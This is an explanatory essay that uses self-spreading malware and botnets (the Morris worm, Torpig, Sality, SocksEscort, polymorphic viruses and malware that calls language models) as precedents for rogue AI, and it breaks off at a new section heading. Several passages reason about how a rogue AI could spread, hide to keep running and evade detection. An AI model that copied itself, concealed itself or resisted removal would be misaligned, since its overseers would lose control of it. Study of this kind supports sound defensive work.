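# Self-Propagating Malware and Botnets as Precedents for Rogue AI

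## Worms, botnets and the Morris worm of 1988

Malware is software that runs on a computer against its owner's wishes. Most malware stays where its author puts it, but self-propagating malware spreads copies of itself. Its two main forms are viruses, which attach themselves to files and spread when people copy or run those files, and worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine over a network without anyone's help. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) traces the word "worm" to the "tapeworms" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. Researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory borrowed the word around 1980 for programs that moved between computers to do useful work. Some of those programs went out of control during tests.

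Modern malware usually does more than spread. A bot is an infected machine that takes remote orders from an operator, the person or group in control, and a botnet is a network of such machines. The operator sends orders and updates over a command channel, often called command and control or C2. In the simplest arrangement, each bot periodically connects to the operator's server and runs whatever instructions it finds there. The payload is the further malware or instruction that the operator has the machines run, such as a password stealer. A worm can build a botnet, but criminals also recruit bots through email attachments and fake downloads, and a worm can spread without an operator.

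Rogue AI means an AI system that acts, and may copy itself, outside anyone's control. The worry is that such a system would get onto computers without permission, keep running there and survive attempts to remove it. An AI-driven worm, which uses a model to choose its next move, would be one way this could happen. People who worry about rogue AI look to malware as a precedent because it is the one kind of software that has spread and survived against the wishes of the machines' owners. Defenders have been fighting malware for almost forty years, and many have documented what they tried.

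Worms and botnets differ from rogue AI in their ability to adapt. An ordinary worm does only what its author wrote, and when a botnet changes its methods after a setback, it is normally because a human operator changed them. If a past defence worked because the code could not adapt, its success is little evidence that it would work against an AI system that can.

### How fast a worm spreads

The usual model of worm growth is the one epidemiologists use for a disease in a closed population:

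dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected machines at time t, dI/dt is the rate at which that number grows, and N is the number of vulnerable machines, infected or not. The constant b is the number of machines that one infected machine takes over per hour at the start, when almost every target is still uninfected. The factor (1 − I/N) is the share of vulnerable machines not yet infected. Early on it is close to 1, and the number of infected machines grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/b hours. Later, most of the machines the worm finds already carry a copy, and growth stalls.

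Suppose a hypothetical worm starts on one of 6,000 vulnerable machines and the number of infections initially doubles every 20 minutes. Then b is 0.693 divided by a third of an hour, or about 2.08 per hour. The equation reaches N/2 at time ln(N − 1)/b, which is 8.70/2.08, or about 4.2 hours. After two hours the worm has infected only about 60 machines, one percent of the total, but about an hour after the halfway mark it has infected 90 percent. Doubling the number of vulnerable machines would delay the halfway mark by only 20 minutes.

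Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, applied this equation, with a for I/N and K for b, to Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. They fitted it to the hourly count of probes arriving at one organisation, the Chemical Abstracts Service, and got a rate of 1.8 per hour, a doubling about every 23 minutes. The worm was programmed to stop spreading at midnight, and by then it had nearly run out of new servers to infect. Some machines with wrong clocks kept it going until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again. This time the rate was about 0.7 per hour. The code was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that the worm had fewer targets, a little under 40 percent as many as before. Administrators had fixed more than half the vulnerable servers in eleven days, which slowed the worm.

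The model is simple because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that nobody patches anything during the outbreak, that every infected machine is equally effective and stays infected, that the worm picks targets at random, and that reinfecting a machine has no effect. It still fit Code Red well. It fits the Morris worm less well, because that worm looked up its targets in files on each machine it entered, and reinfections had a large effect.

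### The Morris worm

In the autumn of 1988 the Internet connected about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, government laboratories and research companies. At about 5 pm Eastern time on 2 November someone started a program on a machine at Cornell University, though some investigators thought it was launched from MIT. By the next morning it had reached Berkeley, Stanford, Princeton, Lawrence Livermore and dozens of other sites. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, called it "the first major network-wide attack on computer systems". The two fullest technical accounts use different names for the program. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, argued for "worm", the term that prevailed, because the program ran independently and altered no other program. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, preferred "virus", by analogy with biology,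 with the running process as the host cell.

The worm could infect only two kinds of machine, Sun 3 workstations and VAX computers running Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. It used several methods to break in. One exploited sendmail, the program that handled email, which had a debugging option that let a sender put commands where the recipient's address should go. Many vendors and administrators had left the option on. Another exploited finger, a service for looking up other users, which set aside 512 bytes for each request and never checked the length. The worm sent 536 bytes, and the surplus overwrote the address the program would jump to next, so that finger opened a command shell for the worm. This worked only on VAXes. On a Sun the same string crashed the service, although Spafford noted that a competent programmer could have written a Sun version in a few hours.

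The other routes relied on people's habits. Unix kept each user's encrypted password in a file that anyone could read, so the worm could encrypt its own guesses and compare them without leaving a trace in the security logs. It tried the user's own names and simple variations, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it broke more than half their passwords. It tried each password it found on the same user's accounts on other machines. It also used the lists that let users of one machine on a local network log in to another without a password.

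Whichever way the worm got in, it first sent a 99-line program, which the victim machine compiled. That program connected back to the attacking machine and fetched the rest of the worm.

#### The one-in-seven rule

The Morris worm had a mechanism to limit reinfection. A new copy looked for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two was chosen at random to quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Spafford guessed that this rule was meant to prevent defenders from running a fake worm that would make every real one quit. He thought the rule was probably the main reason that machines became overloaded.

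Eichin and Rochlis found other flaws in the same routine. When several copies arrived within seconds of one another, most of them failed the check and became permanent too, and a copy that had lost the draw still worked through its password guesses before quitting. Heavily loaded machines missed the time limits for the exchange, so more copies kept running and added to the load. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell alone in one night. Had all of them succeeded, the one-in-seven rule by itself would have left about 32 permanent copies. At the University of Utah, the load on a gateway machine, normally below 10, reached 100 within about an hour.

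This was how people noticed the worm. It destroyed no files, and it hid by running under the name of an ordinary Unix program and replacing its own process every few minutes. Computer experts later told congressional investigators that a slightly improved version could have gone undetected for weeks.

#### How many machines

Almost every retelling says that the worm infected 6,000 computers. The figure comes from a television interview at MIT on the evening of 3 November, when staff said that the Internet had 60,000 computers and that perhaps 10 percent of MIT's 2,000 had caught the worm. Eichin and Rochlis, who were part of the MIT effort, called the infection rate "a pure guess". Reporters took 10 percent of 60,000, and some wrote that at least 6,000 machines had been hit. The abstract of a magazine article, Zalud's *Viruses* (1989), gives 6,200 computers, $96 million in costs and the wrong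 year for the attack.

The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) that nobody had officially counted the infected machines, partly because nobody was responsible for doing so. MIT's share of vulnerable machines may not have been typical. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the network estimated that the worm infected 1,000 to 3,000 machines and cost between $100,000 and $10 million. Spafford's remark that it affected less than 5 percent of the machines also implies fewer than 3,000. However, a message from Stanford claimed that the worm had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on that campus. If that was accurate, Stanford's machines alone would come close to the top of the Harvard range. The total was probably some thousands, though even that rests on people's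 impressions. GAO's summary nevertheless gives the figure as "up to 6,000".

#### The repair

Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured copies of the worm within hours. At about 2:30 am on 3 November, Peter Yee of NASA's Ames Research Center warned a mailing list that the network was under attack. Just before 6 am, Keith Bostic of Berkeley sent out a patch for sendmail and advised people to rename their compiler, which the worm needed to install itself. That afternoon Purdue discovered that the worm was reinfecting patched machines through finger, which was still open to attack. By the evening several people had independently worked out how that attack operated, and the Purdue group had confirmed that creating an empty directory with the right name, in the folder where the worm assembled itself, was a simpler defence. The Berkeley and MIT teams had translated the whole program into readable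 code by Friday morning. By Friday evening, two days after the launch, the worm had gone from most sites.

Hardly any of the response to the worm went through official channels. Officials and researchers who met in Baltimore on 8 November credited its speed almost entirely to the Unix "old-boy" network, people who knew and trusted one another and had each other's phone numbers. The network had weak points. When the MIT team phoned Berkeley before dawn to swap code, they had trouble persuading the person who answered that they weren't the attackers. Los Alamos had no Unix expert on site and received conflicting instructions. Spafford's machines were so overloaded that he could not read the mail explaining why, and he assumed a hardware fault and asked for a restart.

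Many sites disconnected from the network, which reliably kept out the worm but also kept out the fixes. Some of those sites relayed mail for others. Eichin and Rochlis judged that the sites which disconnected had hurt themselves and everyone downstream, while MIT and Berkeley could work together because they had stayed online.

#### Nobody could call it back

The *New York Times* named the worm's author on 5 November as Robert T. Morris, a Cornell graduate student and the son of the chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center. Berkeley had already posted its final patches by then, so identifying him did not help stop the worm. Morris could not have stopped it himself either. Spafford pointed out that the code contained no mechanism to halt its spread, and it had no command channel through which to receive orders or updates. One routine occasionally tried to send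 a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, but a coding mistake kept it from sending anything, and even a working version would not have brought back orders.

Morris phoned a friend, Andy Sudduth of Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 am on 3 November with three steps for blocking the worm. One step dealt with the finger flaw, which apparently nobody else had yet found. The warning could have saved a day's work, but it had to pass through a mail relay that was off the network for most of the crisis, and it did not reach MIT until 5 November.

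The worm's lack of a command channel also helped the defenders. No operator could push out a new version, so fixes kept working and the people analyzing the worm were studying code that didn't change. MIT and Berkeley kept their reconstructed source code private in case someone added a destructive line or two and released it again. Spafford thought this could only delay such a release, since by early December he already knew of at least eleven reconstructions. Monitors recorded the last infection attempts from leftover copies around then, a month after the launch.

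#### The first emergency response team

GAO found that users who detected the worm did not know whom to tell. The record of the Baltimore meeting, *Post Mortem of 3 November Attack*, refers to a "quick response team" that would need a common set of analysis tools, and those present recommended a permanent crisis centre. No one acted on this until 29 November, when an intruder used an old flaw in a file-transfer program to break into a machine on the military network. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, then set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first organisation of its kind, at Carnegie Mellon University. Its charter covered only two of the Internet's many networks, and its staff hoped the others would form their own teams.

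### The steps of a shutdown

The defenders of 1988 had to notice the worm and clean it out. Later networks had operators, command channels and money behind them, and shutting one down takes more work. In the order in which defenders usually need them, the steps are:

1. Noticing the network, which includes recognising its code when that code changes from copy to copy, and estimating how many machines it holds.
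2. Cutting the command channel. Defenders have blocked the addresses where bots look for orders (as with Conficker, a worm whose copies computed a new list of web addresses every day), seized the operator's servers, and fed false addresses to bots that pass orders among themselves.
3. Cleaning the infected machines, which belong to other people, many of whom have no idea that anything is wrong.
4. Stopping the people behind it, since an operator who has lost one botnet can build another.
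5. Checking whether it returns, under the old name or a new one.

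## Noticing a network that hides, and counting its machines

People noticed the Morris worm because it accidentally overloaded their computers. Criminals who make money from infected machines try not to overload them, since an owner whose computer works normally has little reason to clean it. Sality, a botnet that authorities disrupted on 31 August 2026, had been running for 23 years. According to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, the owners of its machines typically did not know that anyone else was using them.

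### What an infection earns

Most ways of making money from a botnet bring in more the longer a machine stays infected. An operator can rent out the machine's internet connection, send spam through it, or wait for its user to log in to a bank. An infection's total income is roughly its daily income multiplied by the number of days until someone removes it. If the chance of removal is the same every day, the average number of days is one divided by that chance.

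Suppose an operator can choose between two payloads (the numbers here are invented). The quiet one earns 5 cents a day and has a 0.5 percent chance of being removed each day, so it lasts 200 days on average and earns $10. The loud one runs the processor at full capacity and earns 50 cents a day, but owners notice it, so its chance of removal is 10 percent a day. It lasts 10 days on average and earns $5, half as much as the quiet one.

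Ransomware reverses the result because it earns nothing until the victim notices it. It encrypts the victim's files and demands money for the key, so extra days add little. If 3 percent of victims pay $500, the average machine brings in $15, more than either payload above. The operator still has reason to stay quiet until the encryption is finished.

A loud payload is also more attractive when machines are cheap to infect. The calculation so far assumes that the operator cannot replace a lost machine. If the operator instead keeps the network at a fixed size and pays c dollars to infect each replacement, each machine brings in 0.05 − 0.005c dollars a day with the quiet payload and 0.50 − 0.10c with the loud one. The loud payload earns more whenever c is below about $4.74. Someone who can find unprotected cameras by scanning the internet, at almost no cost, has little reason to make each infection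 last.

Distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for hire, in which a customer pays to have many machines flood a target with traffic, are a mixed case. The attack is obvious to the target, but the camera or router sending the traffic may keep working well enough that its owner sees nothing wrong. These attacks therefore attract more attention from the police than from the owners of the machines.

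### Quiet networks and loud ones

SocksEscort was an almost entirely quiet business. It infected home and office routers and sold access to them, so that a customer's traffic appeared to come from an ordinary household. The service began in 2009, and most security tools failed to detect its command servers for a very long time, a researcher at Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecoms company Lumen, told CyberScoop (*Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*). Krebs on Security (2023) reported that AVrecon, the malware behind the service, had largely escaped public attention since researchers first spotted it in mid-2021. By the time police in several countries shut SocksEscort down in March 2026, its payment platform had received about $5.8 million.

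Most of the harm fell on people who didn't own the routers. The Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware* lists a New York cryptocurrency customer who lost $1 million and a Pennsylvania manufacturer that lost $700,000 to criminals using the service.

SocksEscort's size is unclear because sources differ on what was counted. Tom's Hardware's *DoJ dismantles botnet made of 360,000 infected routers and IOT devices* gave a total of 369,000 devices over 16 years, and The Brussels Times' *Europol disrupts botnet funneling abuse material through home routers* reported Europol's count of more than 369,000 compromised routers and other devices. But the Justice Department wrote that SocksEscort had offered access to about 369,000 different IP addresses, which identify internet connections, and only since the summer of 2020. One router can have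 many addresses over the years, so the number of devices in that period was probably lower. In February 2026 the service listed about 8,000 infected routers for sale.

A network can also last a long time even if each infection is short. Black Lotus Labs saw an average of 20,000 SocksEscort victims a week from early 2024, and a total of 280,000 different addresses from early 2025. If the weekly average held for the roughly 60 weeks from early 2025 to the shutdown, each address appeared in a little over four weeks on average. Routers that changed address would be counted more than once, so the infections may have lasted longer. But the figures would fit an operator who constantly replaced lost routers, in which case hiding the command servers mattered more than keeping any one router infected.

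Better data on how long infections last is hard to get, even from the criminals' own records. When police seized the database of Rhadamanthys, a program that steals passwords, it held only the dates on which each victim first and last appeared. A machine could have had several infections between those dates, according to the *Rhadamanthys Historical Bot Infections Special Report* from the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that collects data on infected machines and passes it to network owners.

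Operators put effort into hiding, which is indirect evidence that they expect to gain from long infections. *Your Botnet is My Botnet* (Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues, 2009) describes Torpig, which stole bank and email passwords. It arrived with a second program that loaded before Windows, which kept most antivirus tools from finding it. The malware stored its parts under names copied from neighbouring files. When a user opened a bank's login page, Torpig inserted a form asking for card details into the real page, so the address and padlock looked correct.

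Sality's operator also mostly chose quiet payloads, but they did not pay especially well. For its last eight years, Sality mainly delivered a program that replaced copied cryptocurrency addresses with the operator's own, diverting payments. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by CrowdStrike, the security company that ran the technical side of the takedown, puts the proceeds at $150,000 or more, or at least about $19,000 a year. Other payloads may have brought in extra. The operator also launched at least three DDoS campaigns, including one against a Ukrainian web forum the day after Russia's 2022 invasion began, and the botnet survived them all.

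Some conspicuous botnets have grown far larger than SocksEscort, so stealth is clearly not necessary for growth. In 2026 authorities disrupted four botnets that rented out DDoS attacks, some of which reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Hackread's *Global Police Strike Dismantles Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid, and Mossad Botnet Networks* reported that the four had together compromised over three million devices and that one of them, Aisuru, had sent more than 200,000 attack commands.

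Lists of known botnets overrepresent loud ones, because they are easier to find. Black Lotus Labs followed about 200 Rhadamanthys command servers a day and estimated that the wider industry was tracking about a fifth of them. Help Net Security's *Cybercriminals move deeper into networks, hiding in edge infrastructure* added that more than 60 percent of the servers initially went undetected on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses against many companies' tools. The quiet botnets we know about are also skewed toward those that lasted, because a quiet network that antivirus software wipes out within a month rarely gets a name, while one that survives for 16 years makes the news. The known cases therefore don't show how often stealth succeeds.

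So stealth pays best when income builds up day by day and new victims are hard to get, but not in all circumstances. A rogue AI whose goal was to keep running might also do best by hiding, since every extra day would count. Unlike SocksEscort, though, it would need a lot of computing power to run a large model, and an owner may notice a slow machine or a high electricity bill.

### Why counts of the same botnet disagree

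Once defenders have found a network, they need to know how many machines it holds, and the answer depends partly on how they define size. A botnet's footprint is the total number of machines it has compromised over some period, while its live population is the number in contact with the operator at any one time. The footprint can be many times larger, because people switch off their computers and some machines are cleaned while others are newly infected.

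Defenders often count infected machines with a sinkhole, a server they control that the machines connect to instead of the operator's. The sinkhole logs the time and source IP address of each connection, but the number of addresses can differ from the number of machines. Internet providers often assign addresses temporarily from a pool, so one machine can appear under many addresses. An office or household may share a single public address among all its computers, so ten infections can appear as one. eWeek pointed to both errors when it compared Torpig with another botnet, Mega-D.

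In a peer-to-peer botnet, where the machines pass orders to one another, defenders can instead crawl the network by asking each bot which others it knows. Crawling can also give a wrong count. Stone-Gross and colleagues recount that researchers who crawled the Storm botnet found uninfected machines mixed in with the bots and a bug that made the bots' identifiers unreliable. Some participants also deliberately fed the network false information.

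#### Ten days inside Torpig

Researchers had an unusually good chance to compare counting methods on Torpig, because each bot sent an identifier with the stolen data. The bots computed the web addresses where they would look for orders, and the operators had not yet registered the addresses for the coming weeks. Stone-Gross and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Barbara, registered them and set up a server that the bots accepted as genuine. They controlled the botnet from 25 January to 4 February 2009, when the operators sent out a new version of Torpig through the companion program's separate channel.

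Torpig normally computed the identifier from the model and serial number of the machine's hard disk. The researchers counted 180,835 identifiers, but in 2,079 cases reports with the same identifier listed different operating systems, language settings or malware versions, so some machines evidently shared an identifier. The researchers then counted distinct combinations of all these fields and got 182,914 machines. They removed 40 that looked like the virtual machines researchers use to study malware and 74 that had sent requests no real bot would send.

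That left 182,800 machines. The same ten days of logs also supported very different answers:

| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---:|
| Different addresses over ten days | 1,247,642 |
| Infected machines over ten days | 182,800 |
| Different addresses in a day (median) | 182,058 |
| Infected machines online at once (median) | 49,272 |

There were nearly seven times as many addresses as machines. New addresses appeared at a steady rate of about 4,690 an hour, while more than three quarters of the machines had reported within the first 48 hours. The total number of addresses therefore depends heavily on how long the log runs.

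Counting addresses worked well over an hour, however. Torpig bots reported every 20 minutes, usually before their addresses could change, and the number of addresses per hour differed from the number of machines by only 1.3 percent on average. Over a day the difference was 36.5 percent. It is a coincidence that the daily number of addresses in the table nearly equals the ten-day number of machines. Address changes added about as many to the daily count as were left out because some machines reported only on other days.

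Few botnets allow this kind of check. Conficker's bots sent no comparable identifier. Neither did the Morris worm, which is partly why the estimate of 6,000 infections rested on a guess about one campus.

### The three sizes of Sality

News reports gave three different measures of Sality's size. According to Europol figures in The Brussels Times (2026), investigators had by then linked more than 11 million different IP addresses to the botnet's infrastructure, and its operator could reach up to one million infected computers when it was largest. CrowdStrike gave a figure of just over 15,000 machines, which The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* described as the systems still connected at the time of the takedown.

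These figures are consistent because they measure different things. The 11 million is a lifetime count of addresses, the one million is an upper estimate for the botnet at its largest, and the 15,000 is what was left at the end. CircleID made this clear by describing the two larger numbers as historical reach, but other reports did not. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet's 23-year run* (2026) gave the remaining 15,000 as the number infected over the whole 23 years.

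The lifetime number of infected machines could be well above or below the roughly 1.6 million that Torpig's ratio gives for the 11 million addresses. That ratio, about seven addresses per machine, comes from only ten days of logs. Over 23 years, a long-infected machine could have used far more than seven addresses, which would make the estimate too high, while machines sharing an address would make it too low.

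Even the final count is uncertain. Most of Sality's machines were behind firewalls or shared addresses, where defenders could not contact them directly, so CrowdStrike had to wait for them to contact its sinkholes. The malware checked its list of other machines every 40 minutes, so a computer left running would appear quickly, but one that was switched off would not appear until someone next used it. Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* cites a later version of CrowdStrike's report, read on 4 September, that put the number of infected machines at more than 33,000. The increase may be the same effect that the Santa Barbara group saw, with the total rising over the first few days as more machines reported.

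Either way, the takedown cut off at most tens of thousands of machines, not 11 million. If Sality had about one million machines at its peak, it had lost more than 95 percent of them before the operation began.

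## Recognising malware that changes its own code

Defenders have to tell malicious files from harmless ones before they can clean a machine or even be sure that it is infected. The oldest method uses signatures, which are strings of bytes found in the malware but not in ordinary programs. An analyst picks a signature from a captured copy of the malware and adds it to a list, and the antivirus program searches every file for the strings on that list.

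Signatures take little computation to check and rarely cause false alarms. A 16-byte string has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38, so if files were random, the chance of finding one particular string anywhere in a terabyte of them would be about 3 in 10^27. Real files are not random, so analysts avoid strings that also occur in legitimate software. But a signature only works if every copy of the malware contains it, and virus writers soon made their copies differ.

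### Encryption, polymorphism and metamorphism

An encrypted virus stores its body scrambled, along with a short routine, the decryptor, that unscrambles it when the file runs. The key changes with each copy, so the bytes of the body differ from copy to copy. The decryptor has to stay unencrypted because the computer runs it first. In early encrypted viruses it was the same in every copy, so defenders took their signatures from it.

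Weak encryption gave them another option. Many viruses combined each byte of the body with the same one-byte key k, using exclusive-or (⊕), an operation that flips the bits wherever the key has a 1. Combining two neighbouring encrypted bytes cancels the key:

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The differences between neighbouring bytes are therefore the same in every copy, and a scanner can search for those instead.

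In the early 1990s virus writers began to vary the decryptor as well. A polymorphic engine is the part of a virus that writes a new decryptor for each copy, using different instructions to do the same job. The best-known, the Mutation Engine, came from a Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger, and other people could add it to their own viruses. For example, an engine that builds a decryptor from 20 steps, with four equivalent ways to write each step, could produce 4^20 decryptors, about 1.1 trillion, which is far too many to list. In 1996 Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* estimated that building detection for a single polymorphic virus took days or months in many cases.

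However, the body was still the same in every copy once the virus had decrypted it, so defenders let the virus do the decryption. The scanner runs a suspicious program in an emulator, a simulated computer where it can do no harm, and then searches the simulated memory for a signature of the body. The scanner never needs to recognise a decryptor, so it doesn't matter how many the engine can write. *Hunting for Metamorphic* (Ször and Ferrie, 2001) compares a scanner that has an emulator to one on steroids. Emulation is slow, though, and the scanner has to decide how long to run each file. It also protects only machines that have a scanner, and the polymorphic virus Sality lasted 23 years.

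A metamorphic virus has no constant body for the emulator to uncover, because it rewrites all of its code in each copy, including the code that does the rewriting. Simile, a Windows virus from 2002, translated its machine code into a simpler intermediate form, stripped out the padding that the previous generation had added, rearranged and re-expanded the instructions, and translated the result back. Without the stripping step, each generation would have been longer than the last. Most of Simile's code was the engine that did this rewriting. Simile also had a polymorphic decryptor, which *Striking Similarites* (Perriot, Ször and Ferrie) analyses alongside the metamorphic code.

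Although Simile's code changed, every copy still looked for other programs and infected them. One way to exploit this is to undo the variation. In *Defeating polymorphism through code optimization*, Perriot borrowed techniques from compilers, which turn human-written code into machine instructions and remove needless steps along the way. Simplifying two variants this way should bring them closer to a common form.

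Statistical methods can also detect malware that changes its own code. *Hunting for metamorphic engines* (Wong and Stamp, 2006) measured how similar the variants from several virus generators were to one another. It then tested two detectors, one based on that similarity measure and the other on hidden Markov models, which learn the typical sequences in a family of files and score how well a new file fits. Both detected every metamorphic virus in the test set with very high accuracy, while popular commercial scanners missed the highly metamorphic ones. This suggests that the scanners could have caught the viruses they missed, but it is weak evidence about how the detectors would perform on an unseen engine, because the test set contained only the output of known generators.

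Defenders can also ignore the code and watch what a program does, either in an emulator or on a real machine. A program that inserts itself into dozens of other programs is suspicious however its instructions are written. But installers and updaters also modify other programs. Suppose a monitor checks a million programs, ten of them malicious. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless program in a thousand, about 1,000 of its roughly 1,010 alarms are false. False alarms are one reason signatures remained useful after behavioural detection arrived.

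Virus writers still prized metamorphism in 2013, when Ferrie's *Read the Transcript* called it their "holy grail" and described a new attempt at it in JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Ferrie attributed its appeal to an assumption that metamorphic viruses are harder to detect than other kinds.

### Why no detector can be perfect

Better detectors raise the question of whether some program could recognise every virus without error. The computer scientist Fred Cohen (1987) proved that none could. His proof, which also appears in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, works by contradiction:

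1. Suppose that a perfect detector D exists. Given any program, D always finishes and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
2. Write a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself. If D answers "virus", CV does nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects other programs.
3. If D answers "virus", CV never infects anything, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D answers "not a virus", CV does infect other programs, so D is wrong again.
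4. D is therefore wrong about CV whatever it answers, and no perfect detector exists.

Cohen's program is tailored to one detector. Another detector could get CV right, but a different program would then defeat that detector. David Chess and Steve White of IBM proved a stronger result in *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), showing that there can be a single virus that every detector gets wrong in at least one case.

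Each copy of their virus contains a test routine. The copy runs the routine on itself and spreads only if the routine returns "no". When it spreads, it can replace the routine with any other program. So for any proposed detector of this virus, there is a program that uses that detector as its test routine. If the detector clears this program, it spreads, so it was a copy of the virus and the detector missed it. If the detector flags the program, it never spreads, so the detector has raised a false alarm. Every detector therefore gets at least one program wrong, even under a looser definition of detection that allows any answer about programs that carry some other virus.

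Chess and White noted that their result had little immediate effect on real virus detection. Both proofs rule out a detector that is right about every possible program, but a commercial scanner only has to do well on the programs people actually run. The proofs also count harmless mistakes as errors. A scanner that flags Cohen's program is technically wrong, because the program does nothing once flagged, but nobody loses anything by deleting it.

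Spinellis found that reliably identifying mutating viruses of limited length is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. This result again concerns the worst case. "Impossible doesn't mean hopeless", as Evans (2017) put it in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, and a scanner with a time limit can still handle most files.

### What the engines could not change

Polymorphic viruses used engines that changed how their code was written but not what it did. Each engine's author also fixed the range of variation in advance, so an antivirus company that understood an engine could recognise everything it produced, including copies that did not yet exist. Comparing these viruses to organisms that mutate to escape an immune system is therefore misleading.

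When a scanner happened to miss one copy of a polymorphic virus, the virus gained no lasting advantage, because its engine wrote new decryptors for that copy's offspring instead of passing on the one that had worked. Virus writers did the selecting, by seeing which of their programs scanners caught and writing better ones. Marion, a computer scientist who studies the theory of self-reproducing programs, observed that in practice a virus starts to compute something different when someone updates it to patch it or add a function.

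Malware can gain a function by accident. If a virus reaches a machine that already has a worm on it, it may infect the worm's file like any other program, and the worm then carries the virus wherever it spreads. In 2012 the antivirus company Bitdefender described a password-stealing worm called Rimecud that the Virtob virus had infected. The unplanned combination could do more than the worm alone. But people had written both parts, so it is much weaker evidence of evolution than a worm that developed a new way to break into computers would be.

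Emulation and signatures detected most polymorphic viruses because the mutation engine and the decrypted body stayed fixed. A rogue AI that could write itself a new engine would take away that advantage.

### Malware that calls a language model

In 2025 the security researchers at Google began to find malware that asks a language model for code while it is running. The November report in this series, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), covered five families of malware with some AI component, of which the group had seen three in real operations. Its February 2026 successor, also titled *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), added HONESTCUE, and the Google Threat Intelligence Group report of May 2026 added CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM. The programs in which a model supplied code were:

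| Malware | What the model supplied | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | New versions of the malware's own source code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Scripts for a ransomware program | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Windows commands for collecting files and system details | In use against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and starts further malware | Probably a proof of concept |
| CANFAIL, LONGSTREAM | Harmless-looking filler code | In use against Ukrainian organisations |

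PROMPTFLUX is the closest to a metamorphic virus. It sent Gemini, Google's language model, requests for code that would get past antivirus software. One version prompted it to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour. But in the samples Google examined, the author had disabled the function that would install the new code, and the malware could not compromise a victim's network or device. It also logged the model's replies, which would help a developer still testing it.

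The hourly version's instructions required the model to keep the same decoy program, Gemini access key and self-rewriting logic in every rewrite. The key gave Google a way to act without recognising any particular variant, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the activity.

Another weakness of rewriting with a model is that the model can make mistakes, whereas an engine like Simile's swaps instructions for others that its author believes to be equivalent. If 1 percent of rewrites break the program and nothing tests them, a copy that rewrites itself every hour has a 79 percent chance of still working after a day (0.99^24) and 18 percent after a week (0.99^168). An author could reduce these failures by having the malware test each version before replacing the old one.

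HONESTCUE did not change its own code. It sent Gemini a fixed request for a small program, compiled the reply in memory and used it to download the next stage, so no file containing the payload appeared on the disk. The request looked innocent on its own, which makes it hard for a model's safety filters to catch. The samples differed in many small ways, and one user had submitted them all to VirusTotal, possibly to see which ones antivirus products detected. If so, a person was choosing between variants, much as virus writers did in the 1990s. According to the May report, HONESTCUE requested rewritten scripts as PROMPTFLUX did, but the February analysis is more reliable because it reproduces HONESTCUE's actual requests.

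Malware seen in real attacks used models in more limited ways. PROMPTSTEAL, which Google attributed to the Russian state group APT28, sent fixed requests to a model hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ran whatever commands came back. The wording of the commands could vary, but the task stayed the same. Its developers added the better disguises and different command channel found in later samples.

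CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM contained filler that a model had evidently written beforehand. LONGSTREAM checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times, apparently to look like a routine administrative script. CANFAIL still had the model's comments saying that certain blocks of code were unused, which helped analysts see what the filler was for.

Google described what the developers of these programs were trying to evade but gave no figures for how often antivirus products missed the programs. The evidence also comes mainly from one company, which can see requests to its own model more easily than requests to anyone else's. Malware that successfully hid its use of a model would not be in the reports. Still, in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (May 2026), John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, described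 similar malware as "mostly experimental" and said his team was watching for a version that worked at scale.

By then some malware was using a model for more than writing code. PROMPTSPY, a program that gives attackers remote access to Android phones, sent Gemini a description of what was on the screen and received instructions on where to tap. This is a step towards the University of Toronto's AI-driven worm, although PROMPTSPY does not spread by itself. Its operator could replace a blocked Gemini key over the command channel, so disabling one key would not stop it.

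The November 2026 report from Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers using open-source frameworks in which several AI agents work together. *Google warnt*, an article in the German trade magazine IT-Administrator, reports that models in these frameworks write single-use payloads and adjust their tactics in real time in response to the target. A person no longer has to choose which variant to try next. So far these faster attacks have also been less stealthy, since the frameworks generate conspicuous traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code.

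## Blocking the command channel: Conficker's daily domain lists

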